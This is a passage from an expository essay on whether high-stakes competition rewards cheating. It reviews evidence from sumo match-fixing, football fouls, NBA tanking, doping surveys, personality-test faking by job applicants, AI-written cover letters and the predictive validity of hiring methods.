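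A group earns most by investing little, because the prize is the same however much its members spend. But a player who wants to survive only has to do better than the others. Standard theory therefore predicts that players who maximise their earnings will invest 18.75 points, and that players who maximise their chance of survival will invest 25.

Removing the lowest earner should therefore have made people invest more, but it made them invest less. After the first three replacements, investments averaged 25.0 points when the lowest earner had to leave and 27.7 when removal was random. Investments also varied much less when the lowest earner had to leave, and people earned more per round over the whole experiment, 99.9 points compared with 96.6. The threat of removal seems to have made people play more carefully and waste less.

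The result counts against the idea that the threat of elimination always makes people compete more wastefully, although nobody in this experiment could cheat, and investing more is not gaming. The threat was also mild by the standards of most contests. Three out of four players survived each replacement, and anyone who invested 25 points was certain to earn at least as much as the average rival, a safe choice that people don't have when a hundred of them compete for one job. Experience also helped people survive, and newcomers were more likely to leave at the first replacement than when removal was random.

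### Small prizes, short sessions and few rivals

The prizes in these experiments were small. A winner in Hamburg earned €5 more than a loser, and the Australian students took home about A$21 each in total. Larger prizes could increase cheating, but people competing for them usually also have more to lose if caught. The Australian students knew that nobody would punish them, so their behaviour shows how much conscience restrains people but not how they weigh the benefit to their career against the risk of a ban.

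Gaming the number tasks was also equally easy for everyone, because anyone can write a higher number on a slip. But in *Muddled Information*, higher stakes distort a ranking because some people are better at gaming than others. Learning to game a hiring test or a citation count can take months, but the laboratory sessions lasted at most about two hours. They were also too short for newcomers to copy the methods of earlier winners, which is how gaming spreads in the simulations.

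The online participants in the 45 designs may also differ from people who enter a fiercely competitive profession. On average, researchers had accepted 99.5% of the participants' previous work on Prolific, and people with such clean records may be more careful. The participants also competed against strangers, and they may care less about beating someone they will never meet.

In all three number contests that measured each person's cheating, one competitor in two won, and the comparison was usually with a scheme that had no competition. These contests test whether competition makes people cheat more. The biggest gap is that they don't test whether people cheat more when only one competitor in a hundred can win than when one in two can, or who wins when people cheat.

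## Natural experiments, match statistics and doping estimates from sport

Professional sport has much of what the laboratory contests lacked, including large prizes, long careers and rivals who meet repeatedly. In *The Stones of Galileo*, the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta calls sports "in many ways the perfect laboratory" for testing economic theories. Data are plentiful, the competitors are experienced, and everyone can see who won.

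Sport also suits this question because athletes perform many times, so a researcher can estimate their skill from hundreds of results instead of one score. Leagues change their rules on known dates, which creates natural experiments. These are events outside the researchers' control that change the rewards for some contests and not others. But athletes hide their cheating, so researchers usually have to infer it.

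### The eighth win in sumo

A top-level sumo tournament lasts 15 days, and each wrestler fights once a day. Wrestlers who win at least eight bouts rise in the official ranking, and the rest fall. Rank largely determines pay. In the 1990s the fortieth-ranked wrestler earned about $170,000 a year and the seventieth about $15,000.

Duggan and Levitt (2002, *Winning Isn't Everything*) studied about 32,000 sumo bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. An ordinary extra win moved a wrestler up about three places in the rankings, but the eighth win was worth about 11, which makes some bouts worth fixing. Suppose that on the last day a wrestler with seven wins meets an equally good opponent who already has eight. If the opponent agrees to lose, the first wrestler's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, which is worth 5.5 places on average. The opponent gives up a 50% chance of an ordinary win,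 or 1.5 places. Both can gain if the first wrestler compensates the opponent. If both needed an eighth win, neither would have a reason to lose on purpose.

In 15-bout sumo tournaments, 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight. Both figures would be 19.6% if every bout were a coin toss. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even compared with other bouts between the same two men. The excess was about 15 points on the day before, and there was none on day 11. If fixing explains all of the last-day excess, half of those bouts were fixed.

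A wrestler who needs a win also has a good reason to fight harder, so the excess alone doesn't prove that bouts were rigged. Duggan and Levitt looked at what happened when the same two men next met. Wrestlers who had won when they needed to won about 10 percentage points less often than in their surrounding bouts against that opponent. By the meeting after that, their results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win and lost showed no such dip. Repaying a favour would explain why a wrestler then lost more often to the same man, whereas extra effort in the earlier bout would not.

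Two more findings are hard to explain by effort. The excess wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of fixing, even though an eighth win was worth as much as ever. Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Duggan and Levitt found no clear excess in bouts involving a wrestler named as clean, though clean wrestlers had just as much reason to try hard.

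This is strong evidence for an incentive effect, because the same men behaved differently when more depended on a win. It also suggests a selection effect. Fixing raises a wrestler's chance of an eighth win by 25 percentage points, so he gains almost three places on average each time he reaches the last day with seven wins. He loses about a third of a place when he returns the favour, plus any cash he pays. A clean wrestler of the same ability does not get this help. But Duggan and Levitt did not test whether fixers were worse wrestlers than the men they overtook. A wrestler who rises above his ability also meets stronger opponents in the next tournament, which should pull him back down.

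*Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (Hori and Iwamoto, 2013) extended Duggan and Levitt's analysis to July 2012 and included trainees, for a total of 390,000 matches. After the original study period, the pattern was less than half as strong. In February 2011, police investigating illegal betting found text messages about fixed bouts. The sumo association punished 23 people, and in the tournaments from May 2011 onwards the pattern was too weak to detect. Hori and Iwamoto caution that wrestlers may have become better at hiding match-fixing.

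A valuable prize led to fixing only where wrestlers had something to trade. Trainees have a threshold too, at their fourth win, and they are competing to reach the ranks where salaries begin, yet their results matched coin tosses almost perfectly throughout. Hori and Iwamoto point out that organisers usually pair trainees who have the same record, so both need the win. Trainees also have little money to buy a bout and are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they can't easily trade favours.

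### Three points for a win

In 1995 Spanish football raised the reward for a league win from two points to three to encourage attacking play, while a draw stayed at one. Under the old rule, a team level late in a match gained as much by scoring as it lost by conceding. Under the new rule, it gained two points by scoring and lost one by conceding, so attacking made sense even for a team more likely to concede than to score. But a team that was ahead now lost two points instead of one if its opponent equalised, which gave it more reason to defend by any means available.

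Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005), compared league matches before and after the change, using the same teams' behaviour in a competition with unchanged rewards as a control. Teams put more effort into attack, but they also committed more sabotage, meaning acts such as fouls that make the other side play worse. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so scoring did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed fewer attempts on their own goal. Attendance also fell.

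Their later data came from the 1998/99 season, when players could also be sent off for a tackle from behind. The control competition should largely correct for this if referees applied the new tackling rule there too. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, avoided the problem by comparing only the last season under the old points rule with the first under the new one. They counted red cards, which remove a player from the match.

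| Score when the player was sent off | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| His team was losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| His team was winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The increase was largest among teams with a lead to protect, as one would expect from the new rewards, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for other features of the matches. But the numbers are small. For winning teams, the rates amount to about 27 red cards in the first season and 60 in the second. Red cards also reflect only the offences that referees see and punish.

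Higher stakes therefore produced both more useful effort and more sabotage. The evidence from other countries that del Corral and colleagues review mostly suggests that the stronger teams benefited. After the same change in Portugal, betting favourites scored more goals, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. A study using data from Britain, Norway and Romania found that leagues became less evenly balanced. If these findings hold, the tougher competition spoiled some matches but may have made the better team more likely to win.

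Weaker teams may still foul more. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which favourites put in more productive effort and underdogs are more tempted to sabotage. This kind of negative link between skill and gaming does the most harm in the selection formula. But a foul has a limited effect on the result, and a team that loses a player usually does worse as a result.

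In 1999 North America's National Hockey League began giving a point to teams that lost in overtime, which had previously got nothing. The change reduced the number of drawn games, as the league intended. But more games went into overtime, because two teams that are level near the end of normal time now share an extra point if neither scores. Playing safe for those last few minutes is rule exploitation, since it breaks no rule, and it takes no special talent.

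### Losing on purpose in basketball

The National Basketball Association (NBA) holds an annual draft in which teams take turns choosing new players. To help weak teams recover, the league has traditionally given the teams with the worst records the best chance of choosing first. A team with no hope of winning the title therefore has a reason to lose deliberately, which is known as tanking. Like the badminton pairs in London, teams that tank are gaming the system by doing badly, because the league uses losing records to identify the teams that most need help.

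The Philadelphia 76ers built a strategy on tanking, or losing on purpose, and other teams copied them. The NBA fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 and the Indiana Pacers $100,000 last season for "overt tanking" (Bellus, 2026, *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*). Fines reach only the blatant cases, since a team can also lose less obviously by resting a tired star or giving young players more time.

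In May 2026 the NBA changed its draft lottery. Sports Illustrated's *The NBA's New Anti-Tanking Rules, Explained* (2026) lists how many of the 37 lottery balls each team will get in 2027, which gives the following chances of the first pick.

| Where the team finishes | Teams | Balls each | Chance of first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records in the league | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Other teams that miss the play-in and the playoffs | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
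| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the play-in games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

The play-in is a short contest for the last playoff places. A team that would finish third from bottom now improves its chances by winning enough games to climb one place. Teams between fourth-worst and tenth-worst gain nothing by losing more games. This is close to Frankel and Kartik's recommendation to give less weight to scores that people can manipulate. At the very bottom, the league has gone further and made extra losses count against a team.

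Teams still have an incentive to tank. A team that slips from tenth to eleventh in its conference raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1%, though it gives up its chance of reaching the playoffs. In *Watching for drop-outs*, Ziller (2026) therefore expects tanking to move up the standings, to teams that could compete for the play-in but choose not to. The league has also widened its powers to punish tanking and can now reduce a team's lottery odds or change its place in the draft, according to the Associated Press' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process* (2026).

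In *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, Engelmann (2026) wrote on 1 December, several weeks into the first season under the new rules, that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. This is consistent with teams responding to the new incentives, but it is an early impression. Tanking has usually been worst in the last months of a season, so the spring will provide better evidence.

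### How many athletes dope

Doping is the best-known form of cheating in sport, and estimates of how common it is differ enormously. Drug tests give the lowest figures, because they catch only athletes who have detectable traces in their bodies when tested. Athletes who are asked directly may lie, so researchers use randomised-response surveys, which let people answer truthfully without revealing whether they have doped.

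In the original version, which *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes, each athlete secretly rolls a die to decide whether to respond to "I have used doping substances" or to its opposite. The researcher sees only "true" or "not true" and doesn't know which statement the athlete was answering. A later version, the unrelated question method, replaces the opposite statement with something harmless. Suppose chance sends a third of the athletes to the question "Was your mother born in the first half of the year?" and two thirds to a question about doping. About half of the first group will say yes, so:

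share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × share who doped)

If 45.7% of all the answers are yes, about 43.6% of the athletes doped. A single yes does not show that an athlete doped, because the athlete may have been answering a question about a birthday.

Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes this way at the 2011 World Championships in athletics and the 2011 Pan Arab Games, and published the results in 2018. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that they estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5% of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan Arab Games were positive. If the survey was right, a test would have caught only about one in 90 dopers at the World Championships.

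The figures have critics. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates from a different survey method, the single sample count, used at the same two events. Athletes see a list of statements, one of them about doping, and report only how many apply to them. If the list also has four harmless statements, each true for half of all people, those add 2 to the average count, so an average of 2.2 means that 20% have doped.

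| Event in 2011 | Unrelated question method | Single sample count | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.5% |
| Pan Arab Games | 57.1% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The two methods give different results even about which event had more doping. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), who are on the other side of the dispute, compare the methods in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*.

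Athletes who rush through the unrelated question method and answer at random push its estimate towards 50%, which is close to both of its results. But more than three quarters of the athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21% into 43.6%, and random answers alone can't explain an estimate above 50%, like the one from the Pan Arab Games. Other errors make the estimates too low. Some people say no whatever the instructions tell them, because a yes feels like a confession. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* calls this "self-protective no-saying" and tries to correct for it.

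Researchers can also estimate doping from blood samples, which doesn't require athletes to answer honestly. Drugs such as EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, leave unusual patterns in the blood after the drug has gone. In 2011 Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues estimated from these patterns that about 14% of samples from elite track and field athletes showed blood doping, with estimates for individual countries ranging from 1% to 48%. The overall figure is far above the rate of positive tests and below most of the survey estimates. The blood and survey estimates could both be right, because the surveys covered every banned drug and method over a whole year, while blood profiles reveal only blood doping.

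These estimates leave little doubt that drug tests miss most doping, but it is less clear how much of the doping is a response to high stakes. An indirect survey of about 3,000 triathletes, cited in *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*, estimated that 13.0% had doped in the previous year. That is lower than the estimates for the World Championships, as we would expect if higher stakes encourage doping. But triathletes and world-class runners differ in many ways besides their prizes, and 13% is a lot for a sport in which most entrants have no prospect of making a living.

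### Whether doping changes who wins

A doping rate of 44%, or of 20%, doesn't show whether dopers are more likely to win unless it can be compared with the rate among medallists. Randomised surveys are poorly suited to measuring that rate because they hide each person's answer. Researchers could survey medallists as a separate group, but the built-in randomness makes estimates for small groups imprecise. With 100 medallists and the odds in the example above, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

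In the doping game, the better runner could lose if the drug helped her rival more. A rule in cycling made such unequal benefits almost inevitable. From 1997 the sport's governing body stopped men from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood by volume, as a crude limit on EPO. A rider with a natural level of 41% could add nine points, while a rider with a natural level of 48% could add only two. If both doped up to the limit, the drug would help the first rider much more, and he might have been slower when clean.

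Extra red cells don't always make cyclists faster in a race, though. In 2017 Jules Heuberger and colleagues published a trial in which 48 well-trained cyclists received either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The EPO group produced more power in a laboratory test of maximum effort but was no faster in a race up Mont Ventoux. The cyclists were not professionals, and an average can hide individual differences. A gain too small to detect in a trial of 48 people could also decide a race between champions.

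The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let athletes take banned drugs openly. Swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters competed for prizes that included up to $1 million for beating a world record. The organisers promised superhuman performances, but Bangor University (2026) reports that only one time in the 22 events was faster than a world record. Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds under the official mark. He had recorded a similar time in a demonstration the year before. McDonald notes in *Sport or circus?* that he was also wearing a type of swimsuit that has been banned for about 15 years. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from drugs.

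Three athletes who said they had taken no drugs won events: Fred Kerley in the men's 100 metres, Tristan Evelyn in the women's 100 metres and Hunter Armstrong in the men's 50 metres backstroke. The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* reported that a screen at the venue showed 90.5% of the athletes were taking testosterone, 78.6% growth hormone and 40.5% EPO. Front Office Sports (2026) counted 42 competitors, and 90.5% of 42 is 38, so if the screen was right, at most four athletes were clean. Clean athletes would then have made up no more than 10% of the field but won about 14% of the events, which is the opposite of what a selection effect would produce.

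Three wins are far too few to measure anything precisely, and nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the clean winners may simply have been the best athletes present. Mata (2026) reported that Kerley won in 9.97 seconds, well short of his personal best of 9.76. The drugs probably did help some people, since The Express Tribune (2026) reported more than a dozen personal bests, several by athletes who had come out of retirement. But the Games do show that a very good clean athlete can win even when nearly everyone else is openly using drugs.

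Another way to test whether competition rewards cheating is to see how results change when enforcement gets stricter. The clearest evidence comes from sumo, where wrestlers who needed an eighth win stopped winning unusually often when journalists were watching. In doping, the effect of enforcement is harder to isolate. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a 2024 survey of American athletes, found no more doping in sports that the country's anti-doping agency considers high-risk than in other sports. The researchers suggest that heavier testing in the high-risk sports may have brought doping down to the level elsewhere. The agency may also have misjudged the risks, or athletes under heavier testing may be more reluctant to admit doping. The survey didn't cover competition results, so it can't show whether clean athletes moved up the rankings.

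### How far cheating can displace skill

Evidence from sport best supports the incentive effect. Wrestlers fixed bouts when an eighth win was at stake, and footballers fouled more when a lead was worth more. In both cases, the value of a particular win changed, but the number of rivals for each place stayed about the same. These studies therefore show that larger rewards for winning lead to more gaming, which is only part of the claim about tougher competition.

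The selection effect has less support. It can be calculated from the sumo figures, and it is likely wherever doping is common in some countries and rare in others, but none of these studies counted the cheats among winners and losers. Nobody has shown displacement directly either, although it must happen sometimes, as when a clean runner finishes fourth because a slightly less talented doper won a medal.

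Doping can make up for only a limited gap in skill. Suppose it improves a sprinter's time by at most 3%. A doped winner who runs 10.0 seconds would then have run no slower than about 10.3 clean, which is still faster than almost anyone alive. An advantage of that size may decide which of several superb athletes wins, but it can't put an ordinary club runner in the final. So even if most finalists at a championship were doping, it would not follow that they lacked skill.

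That limit exists because a race measures running directly and a drug can add only so much speed. A written test or a CV measures less directly how well someone will do a job, so an applicant with a stolen answer sheet can go from the bottom of the list to the top.

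## Experiments and field studies of job applicants

Job applicants can cheat on a personality questionnaire because it is usually obvious which answers an employer wants, and employers can't easily check them. These questionnaires measure traits such as conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and reliable, and few people who want a job will admit that they waste time. Psychologists call giving such false answers faking, and have studied it for decades, partly because they can give the same person the same questions with and without a job at stake.

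### Fakers at the top of the list

*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) studied 197 applicants for seasonal work at a Colorado ski resort, mostly as housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers and front-desk clerks. 73 people who already had those jobs answered the same questions and were promised that managers wouldn't see their answers. The questionnaire included a scale for detecting fakers, which counts claims that are too good to be true, such as never swearing.

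On this scale, applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than the existing staff. The researchers classed applicants as extreme fakers if they scored at least three standard deviations above the staff average. They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete answers by conscientiousness and counted the extreme fakers at the top of the list.

| Share of applicants chosen | Number chosen | Extreme fakers among them |
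|---|---|---|
| 100% | 162 | 13% |
| 50% | 81 | 23% |
| 20% | 32 | 44% |
| 10% | 16 | 56% |
| 5% | 8 | 88% |

This is a selection effect measured against all the applicants, a comparison that was not possible in the studies of sport. However, the last row represents only seven people out of eight. The resort also used an ability test and an interview, so the table shows whom it would have chosen by questionnaire alone.

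The scale probably also counts some honest people as fakers, since a few applicants really don't swear. Even among existing staff, who had nothing to gain, people with higher faking scores tended to score higher on conscientiousness, with an average correlation of about 0.23 across the six parts of that trait. Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. *Do applicants fake?* compared people's answers when applying for a job with their answers when later asked to respond honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference counted as faking.

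Every row of the table comes from the same set of answers, so the table can't show whether people fake more when jobs are scarcer. *Effects of Perceived Selection Ratio on personality test faking* describes an experiment in which 150 students believed they faced different odds of success. But only 25 students took each version of the questionnaire at each level of odds, too few to detect a modest effect.

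Rosse and colleagues didn't measure how anyone performed on the job. In 2003 Rose Mueller-Hanson, Eric Heggestad and George Thornton published an experiment that did measure performance, using a short laboratory task in place of a job. Students answered questions about their drive to achieve, some with the offer of a reward for scoring well, and then all of them did the same task. When the researchers simulated selecting a small share of top scorers from the combined groups, the students offered a reward, who had a reason to fake, took more of the places. They also performed worse on average than those selected from the other group. This is evidence that people who fake can displace better performers, although a short laboratory task may not reflect performance in a real job.

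*The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* (Donovan, Dwight and Schneider, 2014) compared the questionnaire answers that 162 pharmaceutical sales representatives gave when applying with their answers after getting the job. About half had faked on at least one trait, and they performed worse than the rest, as measured by sales training results and sales figures from five months later. But the study covered only people who got the job. If the questionnaire helped decide who was hired, Berkson's paradox could produce this gap even if applicants who faked were as good as those who didn't.

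### Why psychologists disagree about faking

Other psychologists think faking hardly matters. In *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection: The red herring* (1996), Deniz Ones and colleagues pooled earlier research and found that scores on faking scales did not predict job performance. Correcting personality scores for faking did not weaken their correlation with performance. People who scored high on the faking scales also tended to be genuinely more conscientious and emotionally stable.

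In *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied 5,266 people who reapplied for the same job six months after being rejected. These applicants had a reason to improve their answers, yet no more than 5.2% raised their score on any one personality scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed clearly on all five scales. The Hogans' company sells personality tests, so they have an interest in the result, but the sample is one of the largest in this field.

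Stable scores don't prove that applicants are honest, because people who faked the first test may have faked the second in the same way. Applicants also need to know which answers to change to raise their scores. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, studied candidates for supervisor jobs at a large service company. Those who retook the test after failing raised their scores on some traits by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, while those who had passed mostly repeated their earlier answers. Hausknecht points out that Hogan and colleagues studied external applicants, whereas people seeking promotion can get feedback on their test and tips from coworkers.

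Richard Landers and colleagues found signs of such tips among 32,311 people who took an online test for management jobs at a retailer in the United States. In *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011), they report that some applicants gave only the most extreme answers, all 1s and 5s. Over several years this became more common among the company's own staff but not among outsiders, which suggests that a rumour about how to pass was going round. It was more common still among staff who had failed and were trying again. An on-screen warning slowed the spread. Gaming seems to have spread by copying, as it did in the simulated laboratories, though here it took only a few years.

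Much of the remaining disagreement arises because Ones and colleagues looked at the correlation between scores and job performance, while Rosse and colleagues looked at the top of the list. They could both be right about the same applicants. Suppose a questionnaire has a correlation of 0.20 with job performance when everyone is honest, but 5% of applicants, who are no better or worse than the others, inflate their scores by two standard deviations. The correlation falls only to 0.18, a change most studies would miss, but the fakers make up 52% of the top 5% and 85% of the top 1%.

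The employer's loss in this example is moderate. With honest answers, the top 1% would perform 0.53 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With the fakers included, they perform 0.35 better, which is a third less, but the questionnaire was a weak guide to performance in the first place. Five former editors of leading journals reached a similar view in Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*. One of them, Michael Campion, had counted 18 studies of whether faking weakens prediction. Eight found that it does and ten that it doesn't. The editors concluded that employers can't prevent faking, and that the larger problem is that these questionnaires predict performance poorly even without it.

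The two camps also disagree about what counts as skill. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, call them "faking is bad" and "faking is good". On the second view, a person who can work out what an employer wants and present themselves that way has a social skill that most jobs reward. John Hollenbeck, another of the editors, asked how anyone who can't fake a personality question could smile all day at Disney. Tett and Simonet reply that an employer who wants a conscientious wedding planner learns nothing about conscientiousness from a candidate's talent for appearing conscientious. They also argue that the people with the most room to raise their scores by faking are those who would score lowest if they answered honestly, and so are the furthest from what the employer wants.

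In the earlier models' terms, the dispute is over the correlation between skill and gaming ability. Studies of real jobs suggest that this correlation varies from job to job. Tett and Simonet cite one study in which people who faked more sold more, another that found no link between faking and retail sales, and several in which fakers were more likely to misbehave at work, for example by breaking rules.

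In *Whoever You Want Me to Be* (McGee and McGee, 2020), people first completed a personality questionnaire for a flat $7. About a week later they saw a job advertisement that called for an extrovert and answered again, knowing that whoever best fitted the job would win $25. The correlation between their two extroversion scores was only 0.38. If scores follow a normal curve, an employer who used the second score to identify the more extroverted half would classify about 62% of people correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

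More intelligent people adapted their answers better to the advertisement. People with an IQ one standard deviation higher scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on extroversion, on average, but this difference disappeared when the advertisement gave no hint of the desired personality. Faking therefore made the scores reflect intelligence a little, while the employer lost much of the information about extroversion. In another version, people knew they would lose their chance of the bonus if their new answers differed too much from their old ones. They faked much less, and the two sets of scores agreed better than in any other version.

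### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A tailored cover letter used to take time to write, which made it useful to employers, as Spence's theory describes. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened when AI removed most of that effort. Their data come from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients post small projects and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Competition is intense; Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

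The researchers used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals reflected more effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

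In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. Using it broke no rules, but it let freelancers raise their measured tailoring without any gain in skill. Among proposals written with the tool, better-tailored ones tended to take less effort. Once AI writing was widespread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job, and employers gave it much less weight.

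These comparisons don't show who lost work as a result, because AI also changed which jobs clients posted and how productive freelancers were. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. In the model, freelancers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job. Each chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. As in Spence's theory, effort comes more easily to people with more ability, so they usually send better proposals. Employers see only the price, the proposal, and details such as the freelancer's reputation on the site.

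The researchers could see from the data how the chance of winning a job changed with price and effort. They assumed that freelancers had chosen what was best for them, then inferred the ability and costs that would explain each choice. On these estimates, the correlation between a proposal's quality and its writer's ability was 0.55. Reputation and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

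Finally, they simulated the same market with no written proposals, so that freelancers competed only on price and visible details. In the simulation, employers hired people from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and people from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers lost out partly because they tended to need slightly more money to take the work, perhaps because they had better alternatives, so they couldn't match the lowest prices.

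| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring from the top fifth in ability | −19% |
| Hiring from the bottom fifth in ability | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to freelancers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | up by less than 1% |

Employers come out about even because they get weaker freelancers but pay less for them. The loss falls mainly on able freelancers.

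This displacement occurs without any change in the number of rivals or the size of the prize. The estimate depends on a model that infers ability from freelancers' behaviour rather than measuring it with a test. The simulation also removes proposals completely without giving employers anything in their place. News coverage has sometimes overlooked these limits. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* states that AI-written letters led to lower hiring rates and lower starting pay, but those figures come from the simulated market.

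Employers can look for other evidence of ability, as they did on a freelancing platform studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). Freelancers with access to an AI writing tool wrote better-tailored cover letters and heard back from employers more often. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by about half, and employers paid more attention to past work. That should limit the damage for experienced freelancers, but it doesn't help able newcomers with no work history.

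Field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued a good letter by a human more highly. The experiments suggest that AI makes letters less informative even when it doesn't help the people who use it. An earlier version of the paper, by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, also found that AI removed grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

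### Programming contests and work at Google

In a talk that programmers discussed widely in 2015, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said the company had found that, among its recruits, having won programming contests was correlated with worse performance on the job. He suggested that contest winners are used to producing answers fast, while good engineers take their time and make sure things are right. People often cite the story as proof that competitions reward the wrong talent.

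Norvig later withdrew the claim, explaining that the correlation between winning programming contests and job performance had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google collected more data. Few recruits have won a programming contest, and a company that checks many rare traits against performance will find some correlations by chance.

Even if the pattern had been real, it would not have meant that contest winners were worse programmers than other applicants. Suppose they are half a standard deviation more skilled on average. The firm's interview consists of puzzles like those in contests, so their practice raises their interview scores by another half a standard deviation without making them better at the job. Otherwise, the interview measures skill perfectly. The firm hires everyone who scores at least two standard deviations above the other applicants' average.

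| | Average skill of applicants | Share hired | Average skill of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 0.50 | 15.9% | 2.03 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 2.3% | 2.37 |

Contest winners are better than other applicants on average, but those who are hired are worse than other employees. The interview gave winners an unearned advantage of half a standard deviation, so they needed a skill of only 1.5 to be hired, while everyone else needed 2. Without that advantage, the winners hired would have averaged 2.44, slightly more than the other hires.

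So selection alone can produce the pattern Norvig described, but in this example only because the interview overweights contest practice. The firm should require contest winners to score half a standard deviation higher in the interview, or ask questions more like the job and less like contests, rather than avoid hiring winners.

### Interviews and work samples

Employers might make better hires if they used methods that are harder to game. Researchers judge a hiring method by its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. Researchers can measure performance only for applicants who were hired, and the correlation is weaker in this group because their scores vary less. They therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants.

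In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted far too much for a narrowed range of test scores. Many of the original studies had tested existing staff whom the employer had chosen by other means, so the range had probably narrowed very little. The table compares their estimates with those Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. A structured interview puts the same job-related questions to every candidate and scores the answers on a fixed scale, and a work sample asks candidates to do part of the job. The last column shows performance in standard deviations above the average applicant, calculated by applying the selection formula to the 2022 estimates.

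| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Performance of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

On the 2022 figures, an employer who uses structured interviews to hire the best one in ten applicants gets slightly better performers than one who uses a questionnaire to hire the best one in a thousand, and about the same as one who uses it to hire the best one in 10,000. A better measure can therefore improve hiring far more than a larger pool of applicants.

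Several researchers dispute the new estimates. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range of scores among existing staff can be considerably narrower than Sackett's team assumed, so leaving out the adjustment makes validity look too low. Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran made a similar argument about tests of mental ability. The adjustment changes the figures considerably, but structured interviews have much higher validity than conscientiousness questionnaires in both sets of estimates.

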